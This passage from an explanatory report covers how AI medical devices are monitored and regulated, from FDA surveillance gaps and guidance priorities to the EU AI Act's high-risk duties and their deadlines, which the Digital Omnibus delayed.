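Manufacturers already have to report deaths and serious injuries that a device may have caused. That system is poorly suited to detecting a gradual loss of sensitivity, because a doctor who never gets an alert may not know that the tool missed anything. According to Medical Device Network's *FDA seeks industry feedback on AI medical device safety monitoring*, the FDA has noted that the retrospective tests and fixed benchmarks used to evaluate many authorised devices are not designed to predict how those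 devices will behave in changing conditions.

National monitoring is still at an early stage. Yesil reported in December 2026 that the FDA had awarded a contract for a system to track AI devices in use, something regulators had lacked. In August, the FDA asked for comments on how to regulate and monitor devices that use generative AI. Taylor (2026) reports in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* that AI is also among the agency's guidance priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

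Scott Gottlieb, a former head of the FDA, has proposed that Congress create separate rules for models that academic medical centres develop and use. He argues that these models should be neither regulated like commercial devices nor left unregulated, and three experts interviewed for RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models* supported the idea. Academic centres have the patients and staff to run large local tests, so they could meet a requirement for such testing more easily than a small hospital could.

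### European rules and dates

The European Union regulates medical AI under both medical device law and the AI Act of 2024. Device law requires manufacturers to monitor their products after sale. For "high-risk" systems, which include most AI that needs outside certification as a medical device, the AI Act adds duties to manage risks, control the quality of training data, keep logs and provide for human oversight. The people who oversee a system must be able to stay aware of automation bias. Hospitals must monitor these systems, and if they have reason to think one presents a risk, they must stop using it and notify the authorities.

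Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. According to the European Parliament, the new dates are 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws. The later date should apply to most medical AI. The Act's list of stand-alone uses includes emergency patient triage, so the earlier date may apply to some triage software.

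Further legislation could also reduce the AI Act's duties before they apply. Cuatrecasas' *Council of the EU approves Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that such legislation can limit particular requirements where medical device law gives equivalent protection. This would spare manufacturers duplicate paperwork. But device law mainly regulates manufacturers, so the effect on patients will depend on whether "equivalent" protection has to include the AI Act's duties on hospitals.
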